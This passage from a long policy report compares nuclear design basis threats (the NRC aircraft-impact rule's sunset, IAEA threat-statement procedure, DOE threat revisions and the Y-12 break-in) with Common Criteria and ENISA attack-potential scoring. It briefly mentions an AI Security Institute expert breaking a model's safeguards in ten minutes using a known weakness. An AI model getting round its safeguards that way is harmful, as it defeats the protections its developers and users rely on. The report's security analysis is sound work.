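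### The 2026 decision to let the rule expire

The commission had classified the rule as an optional improvement, which later made it easier to remove. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14270, which directed the commission to put expiry dates on many of its regulations. The commission tried to add one to the aircraft rule in December 2025, but withdrew the change in January after receiving six submissions it considered significant and adverse. Two came from state agencies in Nevada and New York.

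In *The Sunset Rule* (2026), the NRC nevertheless set the aircraft rule to expire on April 8, 2027, unless the commission extends it by up to five years. The NRC has promised to publish a full cost-benefit analysis and invite comments before removing the rule.

The commission argues that airport security has improved, that other regulations deal with aircraft hazards, and that the rule now costs too much. *NRC moves forward with sunset of aircraft impact assessment rule* (Nuclear News, 2026) quotes Jeremy Groom, the acting head of the commission's reactor office, as saying that "the enhancement doesn't outweigh the cost."

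The argument about airport security is weaker than it looks. The commission cites stronger cockpit protection as a change since 2009, when it adopted the aircraft rule, but it had already listed reinforced cockpit doors as an existing safeguard in 2007. Other security measures may have improved since 2009, but the commission doesn't estimate how much less likely an attack has become.

The other regulations would cover only part of the gap. Plants would still have to plan for large fires and explosions, and applicants would still have to assess hazards from aircraft accidents. A newer licensing route also requires a comprehensive risk assessment. But the NRC acknowledges that some designers would no longer have to consider a deliberate crash by a large airliner. Emergency plans help operators respond after a crash, but the aircraft rule requires designers to make plants less dependent on that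 response.

The argument about cost is more serious. In 2009 the commission mainly had in mind large reactors with strong containment buildings, so most of the expense came from analysing the designs. Many of the new designs are smaller and may lack such a building, because their developers expect them to release much less radioactive material in an accident. Adding protection against aircraft could therefore cost far more. But the lack of containment may also leave these reactors with less inherent protection against a crash, which is a reason to keep the rule. The commission says that their smaller size and safer designs at least partly make up for this. A designer's assessment would help to show whether they do so fully.

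The commission also points out that it now has many more applicants than it expected in 2009. This raises the total cost of the rule, but also the number of reactors it would protect.

### Whether anyone else has the job

Leaving an attack out of the DBT is easier to defend if somebody else is responsible for stopping it. For hijacked airliners, the commission can name several agencies. The Transportation Security Administration screens passengers, and the military can send fighter planes. Under an agreement with the commission, the North American Aerospace Defense Command would warn plants in real time about a diverted aircraft so that operators could put the reactor in the safest possible state. In March 2006 the commission, the Federal Bureau of Investigation and the departments of defence and homeland security rehearsed their roles in a discussion exercise.

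These arrangements assign responsibility but do not guarantee protection. The commission cannot order the military to defend a plant, and other departments decide whether to install anti-aircraft weapons. The Federal Aviation Administration strongly advises pilots to stay away from power plants, but the commission rejected calls for no-fly zones. Agencies can use a discussion exercise to confirm that they agree on who does what, but not that a fighter plane would arrive in time.

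The division is less clear for ground attackers stronger than the DBT. Several commenters asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to state where a plant's responsibility ends and the government's begins. The commission said a fixed boundary was neither possible nor desirable, and preferred to encourage plants and public agencies to combine their plans. It expected guards to keep fighting a stronger attacker, though less effectively, while local and federal forces came to help.

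There is some sense in not drawing a strict boundary between the guards' responsibilities and the government's, since it might encourage each side to wait for the other. But without one, no agency has to show that it could defeat the attackers whom the guards could not. An AI developer that leaves its most capable attackers to the government would also need to settle who has to show that those attackers can be defeated.

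Some commenters wanted the government to take over guarding plants. The commission said it had no authority to make this change, and estimated that it would require more than 7,000 new federal workers and could cost over $1 billion a year. It also feared that dividing plant staff between two employers would cause confusion in an emergency.

Jaczko suggested a cheaper arrangement, in which the NRC would explore with the Department of Homeland Security a response force of federal, state and local police, modelled on the country's urban search and rescue teams. Its members would train together at nuclear plants and could defend a plant against an attacker beyond the DBT, or retake it. He also wanted a separate regulation to define an "enemy of the state", so that everyone would know when the force was responsible. The final rule included neither proposal.

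## How governments write and revise a threat statement

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) judges the threat and the abilities of private guards together when it sets its design basis threat (DBT). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which advises governments on nuclear security, recommends that officials first assess the threat separately, and only then adjust it for cost and other policy matters. The IAEA's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (Nuclear Security Series No. 10-G (Rev. 1), 2021) explains the procedure. It does not bind governments, but experts from member states helped write it.

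The US Department of Energy, which oversees the sites that make and store nuclear weapons, also starts from an intelligence assessment. It rewrote its DBT four times between 2003 and 2008, and much of the debate over those revisions was about money.

### Deciding who could attack

Under the IAEA's procedure, a government first chooses an authority to lead the work and assigns roles to the intelligence agencies, police, armed forces, border officials and nuclear regulator. Together they write a national threat assessment, which describes the motives, intentions and capabilities of possible attackers but not particular plans of attack.

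The IAEA lists 20 characteristics to consider, including the attackers' number, weapons, funding, willingness to die, computer skills and local sympathizers. Officials should also look at attacks on other kinds of critical infrastructure and at credible capabilities that nobody has yet demonstrated. They have to judge how far to trust each piece of information, based on the source's technical expertise as well as its honesty.

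The lead authority then screens the attackers in the assessment. It identifies the targets where an attack could release radiation or cause a loss of material on a scale the government considers unacceptable. It can drop attackers who lack the capability to cause such harm, and then those who have neither the motive nor the intention. The IAEA urges caution about dropping a highly capable group merely because it seems uninterested, since the evidence about its motives may be poor.

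Officials must not leave an attacker out of the DBT because a facility's existing guards and fences would stop the attack. If they did, the operator could later remove those defences because the DBT would not require them. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it left an attacker out of its threat model because its classifiers already block that attacker, and then removed the classifiers to save money. The IAEA also wants officials to record why they excluded each attacker, and to reconsider the decision when new information undermines it.

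### From a list of attackers to a specification

The authority sorts the remaining attackers into types, such as terrorists or criminals, and describes each type. It should not simply combine the most extreme features of different groups into one type. For example, a large militia and a small team of expert hackers may both be credible threats, but a large militia of expert hackers may not be.

Officials then consider policy factors. They may strengthen the attacker described in the statement to allow for gaps in the intelligence, or so that defences remain adequate as the threat grows. They may also weigh the cost of protection against its benefits, and compare that cost with the cost of protecting chemicals or biological agents that could do similar harm. The IAEA expects cost to lower the level of threat in the statement and most other policy factors to raise it.

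Affordability therefore plays a part in this procedure, as it may in the NRC's. But here officials write down the threat before they adjust it, so anyone cleared to read both documents can see how much of the threat the DBT leaves out. The IAEA could also have asked for written reasons when officials assume a weaker attacker to save money, as it does when they exclude an attacker.

Officials then adapt the description to particular facilities based on their location, design and local threats. Other authorities and affected parties can comment, but the lead authority makes the final decision. Operators can also report how much a proposed requirement would cost and how it would affect their work. Their input is useful because they know their facilities best, but it also lets them argue that the statement should describe a weaker attacker.

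The IAEA's model DBT is a form with one column for armed attackers and one for unarmed attackers. Officials enter the number of people, whether funding is low or high, and whether insiders would help actively or passively. A separate part on cyberattacks includes whether attackers write their own tools, can interfere with the supply chain, and can keep up an attack over a long period.

### Attackers above the line, and a simpler statement

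The government must also choose a level of capability above which it takes the main responsibility for stopping an attack, and the DBT stays below that level. The operator may still help against attacks above it, so the government's contingency plan should fit with the operator's. The NRC, by contrast, declined to say where a plant's responsibility ends and the government's begins.

For less dangerous material, a government can write a representative threat statement instead of a DBT. The authority again screens attackers, groups them and adjusts the result for policy, but it usually works less rigorously and may consult fewer organizations. It does not adapt the statement to individual facilities.

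The two documents also have different readers. Operators receive the DBT, work out how the attacker it describes might strike their site, and design a defence that the regulator evaluates. With a representative threat statement, the regulator works out the attacks itself and writes a list of required measures, which operators can follow without knowing which attacker the measures are meant to stop.

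A list of measures requires less expertise from everyone, but a DBT gives more assurance that the protection suits the site. The IAEA advises governments to consider a DBT for theft of the most sensitive nuclear material and for sabotage that could have severe radiological consequences. It also advises them to consider one for less dangerous material if they know that somebody intends to attack, if a highly capable group's intentions are unclear, or if they have too little intelligence to rely on.

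### When to look again

The IAEA suggests reviewing the threat statement regularly, for example every 12 to 18 months, though a review need not lead to a revision. An attack anywhere in the world can prompt an earlier review, even if it has nothing to do with nuclear material. A change in the law, a new type of facility, or a request from an operator can also prompt one.

Some threats emerge too quickly for this process. The IAEA recommends that authorities share urgent information directly with operators, and suggests agreeing in advance on alert levels, each with its own extra security measures. It also says a government can design a new facility to withstand a stronger attacker than the current assessment describes, because adding protection later may cost more.

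### Twenty-one months to replace an obsolete attacker

The Department of Energy's weapons sites hold plutonium and highly enriched uranium, and some also hold complete nuclear weapons. Contractors run the sites and usually employ the guards. The department has traditionally based its DBT on an intelligence assessment called the Postulated Threat, which the Defense Intelligence Agency leads. The department's 1999 DBT used the same number of terrorists as the previous year's assessment.

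Officials realized immediately after September 11, 2001 that the 1999 DBT was obsolete, but they did not replace it until May 2003. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2004) attributes the delay to the late release of a new Postulated Threat. The intelligence agencies had planned to finish it by April 2002 but took nine months longer because they had other urgent work and argued over how large future attacks might be and how much it would cost to defend against them.

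The department had meanwhile started on its own drafts, and it produced four before the final version. It sent them to its own offices and the contractors. Its normal process allowed 60 days for comments on a proposed policy and another 60 to settle disagreements. Throughout this period, the sites officially had to defeat only the attacker defined in 1999.

They did have alert levels of the kind the IAEA recommends. Within hours of the attacks, the department ordered nearly 30 extra measures, including more guards and more vehicle checks. These cost each site between $18,000 and $200,000 a week, mostly in overtime. The department's inspector general found that the long hours left guards tired and reduced their training. Most sites had not used computer models or full mock attacks to test whether the extra measures would help against a larger group. The department later adopted a new method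 of assessing its defences that accounts for these measures, and GAO reports that the method was in full use by 2006.

### Less than the intelligence assessment

The attacker in the 2003 DBT was stronger than the one from 1999, but in most cases weaker than the one in the Postulated Threat. Only sites and convoys that handled complete weapons had to prepare for a force close to the lower end of the intelligence agencies' range. Other sites with weapons-grade material had to defeat about as many attackers as in the early 1980s.

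The department's security office offered three reasons. It believed that the Postulated Threat applied only to complete weapons, but GAO found that the assessment made no such distinction. The office also said that the assessment described the worst case worldwide over ten years, whereas the DBT covered the next five years in the United States, where terrorists would find it harder to operate. GAO replied that the 2003 assessment, unlike its predecessor, did not distinguish between attacks at home and abroad. Finally, the office regarded the assessment as a reference, not a rule. This was its best argument, because the assessment included a warning against using it as the only basis for security requirements.

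Officials at all levels of the department said that money also played a large part. Some called the result the "funding basis threat", meaning the largest threat the department could afford to defend against.

Preparing for fewer attackers at some sites was especially hard to justify where terrorists might be able to build and detonate a crude nuclear device on the spot. GAO was not persuaded that such an explosion would differ enough from the detonation of a finished weapon to justify the lower number. The department could reasonably argue that a finished weapon would appeal to more terrorists, but that affects the likelihood of an attack more than the number of attackers.

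The United States also had different threat specifications for similar material. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2007) compared the department's sites with the commercial plants that the NRC regulates. The NRC had helped to develop the Postulated Threat but believed that it did not apply to commercial plants. GAO recommended the same DBT for both, since a thief could make a bomb from the material at either. The department and the NRC both declined. The NRC argued that protection should depend on how somebody could misuse the material at a given site, and that sites hold material of different types, forms and quantities.

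### Raising the level, then lowering it

The department issued a more demanding DBT in October 2004 in response to criticism from GAO and Congress and a new review of the intelligence. This time it avoided the slow comment process. According to GAO, it issued later versions of the DBT as directives from the deputy secretary.

The sites needed far longer to meet the new requirements than the department needed to write them. The department wanted the sites to meet the 2003 version by the end of fiscal year 2006, but most sites estimated they would need two to five years even with enough funding. The department gave them until October 2008 to meet the 2004 version.

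The costs were uncertain because most sites had not yet analysed their weaknesses against the new attacker. Before the 2003 DBT, some sites had estimated that ensuring terrorists never reached certain material would cost between $30 million and $200 million. For the 2004 version, GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2005) gives a preliminary estimate of $384 million to $584 million in additional spending over several years, for only five of the department's sites. The department hoped to save money by moving material to fewer places, but its offices could not always agree on who should pay.

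Confusing instructions added to the delay. The department declared the 2003 DBT effective immediately but said sites would carry out much of it in fiscal years 2005 and 2006. Many sites concluded that inspectors should judge them against the 1999 DBT until then. One site planned new work with weapons-grade material under security plans that did not meet even the 1999 requirements, and postponed it after inspectors objected. The list of weapons and tactics the new attacker might use did not appear until February 2004.

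Frequent revision can also waste work. In 2004 GAO warned Congress that sites might have to redo plans based on the 2003 DBT if the department changed it, and the department changed it twice by the end of 2005. Energy Secretary Samuel Bodman approved the third version that year. The trade journalist Lobsenz reported in 2008 that, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, this version reduced the number of attackers by 25 percent, except for Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles warheads, and the convoys that transport weapons and material. The deadline was still 2008, but POGO reported that fewer than half of eleven sites would probably meet it.

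The department exempted some sites, including Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, from the 2005 DBT. Livermore held about a ton of weapons-grade material, and roughly seven million people lived within 50 miles, according to POGO's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2008). The department planned to remove the material by 2012 and did not want to pay for defences it would soon abandon. That may have been a sensible use of money, but the danger would remain until the material left. Early in 2008, Lobsenz reported, Livermore's guards lost a mock battle against the weaker attacker specified in the 2003 DBT.

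The department replaced the DBT with the Graded Security Protection policy in 2008. POGO's *In the Midst of Nuclear Weapons Site Security Test Failures* (2008) revealed the change in August, although GAO dates the policy to November. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2010) describes the new policy as conceptually identical to the old DBTs, but with a generally smaller and less capable attacker than in 2005. POGO's sources said that Pantex and the convoys would still have to meet a standard comparable to the 2004 one.

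There were two explanations for the change. Glenn Podonsky, the department's security chief, had told Congress in March 2008 that the intelligence behind the 2005 DBT was "rather dated", while POGO thought the department mainly wanted to save money. Both may be right, but only the classified record could show how much each mattered. The department had closed much of the gap between its requirements and its defences by lowering the requirements. Most sites stopped working towards the 2005 DBT, which only one of the six sites that GAO examined had put into effect.

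The sites had still become better protected. Between fiscal years 2001 and 2008, annual spending on guards and physical security rose by almost 60 percent after inflation, to $862 million. The department did not tell Congress until 2007 that all its sites could meet the 2003 DBT, the first it wrote after September 11. GAO found that the sites it checked had approved plans for at least that level of threat, and that guards had performed effectively in most inspections.

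In 2016 the department issued a new policy, Order 470.3C, and returned to the name "design basis threat". The order's contents are classified, so the public cannot tell whether the attacker it describes is stronger or weaker than in 2008.

### The break-in at Y-12

Y-12, in Tennessee, is the country's main store of highly enriched uranium. In 2008 POGO said the department had exempted Y-12 even from the 2003 DBT, which is hard to reconcile with the department's assurance to Congress a year earlier. POGO also said Y-12 could not meet the 2005 version until it opened a new, fortified storage building.

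Early on July 28, 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through Y-12's fences and reached that building. They painted slogans on it, splashed it with blood and hammered on the wall before a guard confronted them. They had no guns, explosives or inside help, and were far weaker than the terrorists the site's defenses were supposed to stop.

The department's inspector general found that guards had responded poorly to alarms and that the contractors had failed to maintain important equipment. A camera that should have shown the intruders had been broken for months. Guards inside the building heard the hammering and assumed it was maintenance work.

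The outer defences failed to detect and stop three activists on foot in time, and a better-equipped group could have used the same opening. The incident does not prove that terrorists could have stolen uranium, because the activists never entered the building. Thieves would still have had to break through its walls, overcome the guards inside and escape.

The department's DBT had long covered criminals, violent activists and disgruntled employees as well as terrorists. Terrorists were usually the hardest to stop, so they determined how strong the defences had to be. A defence that can defeat terrorists should also stop three protesters, but only if its cameras work and its guards take alarms seriously, and writing a stronger attacker into the DBT would not have repaired the broken camera.

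Mock attacks may also miss such problems. When GAO interviewed guards at five other department sites for its 2005 report, 38 of the 84 who had taken part in mock attacks called them unrealistic. Some said safety rules had stopped them from running up stairs or climbing fences. Y-12's managers might have learned more about their alarms and cameras from an unannounced test by a few people with bolt cutters than from a large mock assault that the guards had time to prepare for.

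## How Common Criteria scores the effort of an attack

Governments write a design basis threat by deciding which attackers to prepare for, whereas Common Criteria laboratories score the effort it takes to break a product.

### Who evaluates a product

A company that wants a certificate first needs a security target, a document of its security claims for the product. The company can write its own or follow a protection profile, a standard set of requirements for one type of product, such as passport chips. The target of evaluation may be the whole product or only part of it, so buyers need to check what the certificate covers.

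A laboratory then studies the product's design, tests its security functions, looks for weaknesses and tries to exploit them. The company must supply the evidence that the chosen level requires, including source code where necessary. A certification body reviews the laboratory's report and decides whether to issue a certificate. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), which set up the EU's certification scheme, does not let companies assess their own products.

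The rules for scoring attacks are in an annex to the *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022). The Common Criteria Maintenance Board (CCMB) maintains this text for the countries that recognize one another's certificates. The methodology is also an international standard, ISO/IEC 18045:2022, and CCMB's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025) confirms that the two versions have the same content. ISO/IEC published a new edition of the standard, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), in May 2026. The EU's rules still referred to the 2022 edition after the Commission amended them in December 2025.

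Older schemes rated the strength of a product's security mechanisms instead. ITSEC, which four European countries published in 1991, graded it as basic, medium or high. Early versions of Common Criteria had a similar "strength of function" rating for mechanisms that an attacker could defeat by guessing, such as passwords. Evaluators still test the strength of such mechanisms, but they now score guessing on the same point scale as any other attack.

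### The five factors

Elapsed time is the total time an attacker needs to find a possible weakness, develop a way to exploit it and carry out the attack.

Expertise is general skill with the type of product or attack involved. A layman has no particular skill, and a proficient person knows how the security of such products behaves. An expert also understands the underlying algorithms, hardware and protocols, and knows the techniques for devising new attacks. Several proficient people working together still count as proficient. Evaluators use the "multiple experts" level only if different steps of the attack need experts in clearly separate fields, such as cryptography and hardware manipulation.

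Knowledge of the target is information about the product being evaluated. It may be public, restricted to companies that have signed a non-disclosure agreement, sensitive (known only to certain teams at the developer) or critical (known only to a few people). This factor lets evaluators use inside information without making the product look weaker than it is. If an attack depends on closely guarded source code, they add points for the difficulty of obtaining that code.

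Window of opportunity is the access to the product that the attacker needs. Access is "easy" if the attack needs less than a day of access and fewer than ten copies of the product, "moderate" if it needs less than a month and fewer than 100 copies, and "difficult" if it needs at least a month or at least 100 copies. Evaluators treat an attack as infeasible if it doesn't fit into the available window, for example if it takes two weeks but the product changes its secret key every week.

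Equipment is standard if anyone can easily buy or download it. Specialised equipment takes more effort to get. Examples are tools for measuring a chip's power use and hundreds of computers linked over the internet. Bespoke equipment is custom-made, very expensive or subject to controls on its sale.

CCMB assigns these points:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0; up to a week 1; up to two weeks 2; up to a month 4; up to two, three, four, five or six months 7, 10, 13, 15 or 17 respectively; longer 19 |
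| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none: attack infeasible |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

Evaluators can choose a value between two levels when an attack falls near a boundary, and they then add up the points. CCMB acknowledges that the values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies. The totals rank attacks roughly by difficulty, but an attack with 20 points is not necessarily twice as hard as one with 10.

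An attacker's motivation adds no points to the score. CCMB explains that, except in extreme cases, it is hard to estimate the probability of an attack from motivation. Motivation still matters when a company decides how strong its product should be, because a determined attacker is more likely to acquire the necessary skills and tools.

CCMB's worked example is a system that protects accounts with a number of four to six digits. Users may not repeat a digit or choose a sequence such as 7654. In the worst case, the user chooses only four digits, which leaves 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possibilities, or 5,026 without the 14 sequences. The system locks after six wrong guesses but resets its count after five minutes, so an attacker can make five guesses every five minutes without triggering the lock. On average, the attacker finds the number after 2,513 guesses, which take about 42 hours.

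CCMB gives this attack one point because it takes more than a day. A layman could do it with standard equipment and no knowledge of the system. CCMB also describes the attacker's access as "easy", which strictly should add another point, but the product would fail at every level either way.

### From points to a level

Common Criteria has five levels of vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. Each level sets how thoroughly evaluators look for weaknesses and how much effort a successful attack must take:

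| Level | Search for weaknesses | Attackers the product must resist | Minimum score of any successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 | Survey of publicly known weaknesses | Basic | 10 |
| AVA_VAN.2 | Unstructured analysis of the product | Basic | 10 |
| AVA_VAN.3 | Analysis focused on areas of concern | Enhanced-Basic | 14 |
| AVA_VAN.4 | Methodical, planned analysis | Moderate | 20 |
| AVA_VAN.5 | Methodical, planned analysis | High | 25 |

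The same names also describe attacks. An attack with 0 to 9 points requires Basic attack potential, one with 10 to 13 Enhanced-Basic, one with 14 to 19 Moderate, and one with 20 to 24 High. Attacks with 25 points or more are "Beyond High". If a company claims AVA_VAN.5 for a product and the evaluators find an attack worth 21 points, an attacker with High potential could carry it out, so the product resists only Moderate attackers and fails the evaluation.

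A product could pass at AVA_VAN.1 and fail at AVA_VAN.2, even though the minimum score is the same, because evaluators search more thoroughly for vulnerabilities at the higher level. At AVA_VAN.3 and above, they must also search conference papers and university theses for relevant attacks.

Evaluators first analyse each attack they think of on paper, then test only where they need to confirm or disprove the analysis. The analysis does not cover weaknesses in the cryptographic algorithms themselves. One successful attack that scores below the minimum is enough to fail the product. CCMB warns that several weaknesses with high individual scores may together make the product easier to break than any one of the scores suggests.

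A product can pass with known weaknesses if exploiting them takes enough effort. FMV, the Swedish defence agency that runs the country's certification scheme, asks evaluators to report only the weaknesses one category above the attack potential the product must resist. In an AVA_VAN.2 evaluation, these score 10 to 13. Evaluators at that level do not consider attacks that require Moderate potential or more, so a pass is little evidence that the product resists them.

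To choose the level, whoever writes a security target or protection profile can imagine each type of attacker that the product must stop, score what each could manage, and pick a level that covers the highest score. This step is the closest Common Criteria comes to a design basis threat. But a company that writes its own security target can choose a weak attacker, whereas in the United States the regulator chooses the attacker for a nuclear plant.

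### An invented attack on a file server

Imagine that a laboratory is testing a program that companies use to store and share documents. An evaluator discovers that a specially altered file makes the program's preview function run hidden code, which can then copy every document on the server. The laboratory might score this invented attack as follows:

| Factor | Evaluators' judgement | Points |
|---|---|---|
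| Elapsed time | Three weeks to find the flaw and make the attack reliable | 4 |
| Expertise | An expert, because the attack is new | 6 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public manuals and a trial copy | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited practice on the attacker's own copy, then one upload | 0 |
| Equipment | An ordinary computer and free testing tools | 0 |
| **Total** | **Enhanced-Basic** | **10** |

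The program barely passes at AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2, and fails at the higher levels. If the evaluators thought two weeks would be enough, the total would drop to 8 and the program would fail at every level. It would also fail at every level if they judged that a proficient person could do the work. But if the attack required source code that only certain teams at the developer can see, the total would rise to 17 and the program would pass at AVA_VAN.3. Reasonable evaluators could disagree about any of these judgements.

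If someone then published a tool that carries out the attack, a layman could download and use it the same day. The attack would now score 0, although the program had not changed. The original total of 10 does not show that the score could fall this way, because it combines the effort of finding the attack with the effort of repeating it.

### Two scores for a smartcard

Smartcard evaluators do separate them. Their version of the method is in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), published by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) made version 2 of this document part of the EU's rules.

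Identification is the work of finding an attack and showing that it succeeds on the product. It ends with a script, a set of step-by-step instructions. Exploitation is the work of repeating the attack on another card. Evaluators assume that a different attacker does this with the help of the script. They score both phases and add the results:

| Factor | Level | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
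| Elapsed time | Under one hour | 0 | 0 |
| | Under one day | 1 | 3 |
| | Under one week | 2 | 4 |
| | Under one month | 3 | 6 |
| | Over one month | 5 | 8 |
| | Over four months | 6 | 10 |
| Expertise | Layman | 0 | 0 |
| | Proficient | 2 | 2 |
| | Expert | 5 | 4 |
| | Multiple experts | 7 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public | 0 | 0 |
| | Restricted | 2 | 2 |
| | Sensitive | 4 | 3 |
| | Critical (teams that need to know) | 6 | 5 |
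| | Critical+ (a few individuals) | 9 | Not practical |
| Access to the target | Under 10 samples | 0 | 0 |
| | Under 30 samples | 1 | 2 |
| | Under 100 samples | 2 | 4 |
| | Over 100 samples | 3 | 6 |
| Equipment | None | 0 | 0 |
| | Standard | 1 | 2 |
| | Specialised | 3 | 4 |
| | Bespoke | 5 | 6 |
| | Multiple bespoke | 7 | 8 |
| Open samples or known secrets | Public or not required | 0 | – |
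| | Restricted | 2 | – |
| | Sensitive | 5 | – |
| | Critical | 9 | – |

Time counts for more in exploitation than in finding the attack. Several hours of work score 1 point if the attacker spends them once to find the attack, but 3 points if every repetition takes that long. Knowledge of the target usually adds no points in exploitation, because the script already contains what the second attacker needs to know.

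Evaluators classify equipment mainly by its purchase price. Equipment costing up to €10,000 is standard, up to €200,000 is specialised, and above that is bespoke. Evaluators score the number of cards the attacker needs instead of the window of opportunity, because many attacks destroy cards or succeed on only some of them.

An attack that needs too many cards counts as impractical. If a manufacturer plans to make *n* cards, the limit for identification is the lower of 2,000 cards and *n* / (1 + (log *n*)²), and the limit for exploitation is the lower of 500 cards and *n* / (1 + (log *n*)³). With 20,000 cards and base-10 logarithms, the limits are 1,025 and 248. A product that only an impractical attack can break gets the highest rating.

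Smartcards also have different minimum scores. A card passes at AVA_VAN.1 or AVA_VAN.2 only if every successful attack on it scores at least 16 points. The minimum is 21 for AVA_VAN.3, 25 for AVA_VAN.4 and 31 for AVA_VAN.5. These totals can't be compared with those for ordinary software, because they combine two phases. The labels also differ, because ENISA names each range after the attackers that the card resists. An attack with 22 points falls under "Enhanced-Basic" in ENISA's table but under "High" in CCMB's.

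ENISA expects testing a new chip at AVA_VAN.5 to take about three person-months. Evaluators rarely spend more than three months attacking a product, so they sometimes have to estimate how long a full attack would take. They can award the points for an attack longer than four months only if measurements or analysis support the estimate, and the developer can demand further tests. A laboratory may have tools from earlier evaluations, but it has to score the attack as if an outsider without them had carried it out.

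### Samples that real attackers do not have

Evaluators can ask for open samples, which are chips on which they can run their own test software and bypass some of the protections. They can also ask for samples with known secrets, such as a key they choose. Both kinds can save a lot of time. For example, an evaluator may want to find a spot on the chip where a flash of light disrupts a calculation. A normal card might disable itself when it detects the attempt, but with an open sample the evaluator can find the spot without that risk and then attack a normal card there.

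Evaluators calculate two totals to avoid underrating the difficulty of such an attack. One estimates the effort the attack would take without the special samples. The other is the effort they needed with the samples, plus up to 9 points depending on how closely the developer guards them. They normally use the lower total, because a real attacker might steal a sample or get one from an insider.

The exception is an attack that would be impractical without the samples. Evaluators can disregard it if the samples are not publicly available and the developer formally states that ordinary users have no access to the function involved. Evaluators must also consider "sibling products", similar cards already on the market with fewer protections. If an attacker could buy one to prepare with, evaluators give fewer points for their special sample.

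### A published attack on a phone chip

The smartcard method is also used for products it was not designed for. *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (O'Donoghue, 2026) discusses a published attack on Qualcomm's trusted execution environment, a protected area of a phone's processor that runs sensitive code separately from the main operating system. O'Donoghue chairs a group of attack experts at GlobalPlatform, an industry body that sets standards for secure chips.

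The attack combines four flaws. The first lets the attacker write data into the memory of a small program inside the protected area, and the second lets them redirect one of the program's commands. The third lets them run arbitrary code there, and the fourth gives them control of the kernel, the core of the protected system.

O'Donoghue gives each flaw 6 to 8 points for identification, based on one expert with one phone and standard equipment who needs up to a week or up to a month. ENISA's current table would give 8 or 9 points: 5 for the expert, 1 for the equipment and 2 or 3 for the time. But ENISA asks evaluators to score the whole attack instead of each step, so they should count the expert and the equipment only once.

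O'Donoghue does not score exploitation. If each flaw took a week to find, the expert used only public information, and a proficient attacker could repeat the attack within a day, the full calculation would be:

| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under one month: 3 | Under one day: 3 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
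| Access to the target | One phone: 0 | One phone: 0 |
| Equipment | Standard: 1 | Standard: 2 |
| Open samples | Not required: 0 | – |
| **Total** | **9** | **7** |

The sum is 16, just enough to pass at AVA_VAN.2. It would be 18 if each flaw took a month to find. But if a layman could use the script to repeat the attack within an hour, exploitation would score only 2 points, and the product would fail at every level, whichever of the two times it took to find the flaws.

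These totals seem low for such a complicated attack. O'Donoghue says that successful remote attacks on these environments are rare and almost always need several flaws, and he criticizes the smartcard method for hardly considering attacks with several parts. Adding up the scores for all four flaws would give at least 32 points, enough for the highest level, but it would count the same expert four times. It may be better to estimate time more realistically, including the weeks that attackers spend on flaws that turn out to be useless. The calculation also leaves out the effort of first taking control of the phone's media software.

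O'Donoghue has other doubts about using the method for phones. Counting samples makes sense for attacks that destroy chips, but not for attacks over the internet. Many smartcards share keys, but stealing the key from one phone usually compromises only that phone, so the main danger for phones is an attack that works easily on many devices. Unlike many smartcards, phones also get regular security updates. His group is working on a rating method for software attacks, and one of its new topics is how AI agents change the time an attack takes.

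### One person finds it, many repeat it

Two more hypothetical attacks, both on a bank card, show what the separate scores add. In the "design attack", a team obtains sensitive design documents and spends more than a month finding a flaw. Anyone with a card reader and the team's script can then exploit it. In the "laser attack", a proficient person finds a weak spot within a week, but has to repeat the laboratory work for every theft and destroys some cards each time.

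| Factor | Design attack: identification | Design attack: exploitation | Laser attack: identification | Laser attack: exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Expertise | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Knowledge of the target | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Access to the target | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Equipment | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **Total** | **18** | **2** | **8** | **12** |

Both attacks score 20, so either one would limit the card to AVA_VAN.2. But the bank has much more reason to fear the design attack. Once the script is public, thousands of people could each use it in less than an hour. A thief who copies the laser attack still needs days of work, expensive equipment and a supply of cards.

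The bank can therefore learn something from the separate scores that it cannot learn from the total. ENISA adds the two scores because both phases make up the complete attack, and it sets no minimum for exploitation alone. So a card can pass even if an attack that is very hard to find takes almost no effort to repeat. In the extreme case, every card shares a master key, and ENISA awards no points for exploitation once an attacker has extracted it.

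ENISA assumes that whoever finds an attack shares all the details, but acknowledges that this is the worst case, since rival criminal groups may keep their methods to themselves. The assumption is sensible when researchers publish their work or attackers can easily share a method. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's expert used a publicly known weakness to break a model's safeguards in 10 minutes.

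### How the experts agree on the numbers

Specialists drew up the smartcard tables from their experience of evaluations. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), on which ENISA based its version, credits the smartcard industry and an expert group, the JIL Hardware Attacks Subgroup (JHAS). JHAS belongs to the network through which European governments have coordinated their certification schemes.

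One of the group's tasks has been to decide when an attack is no longer new. The first time evaluators use a new technique, they count the time and skill that went into inventing it. Once a certification body declares the technique mature, they stop counting that work. JHAS made sure countries used the same date, because otherwise the same card could get a higher score in a country that still treated the technique as new. ENISA now places this task within the EU scheme.

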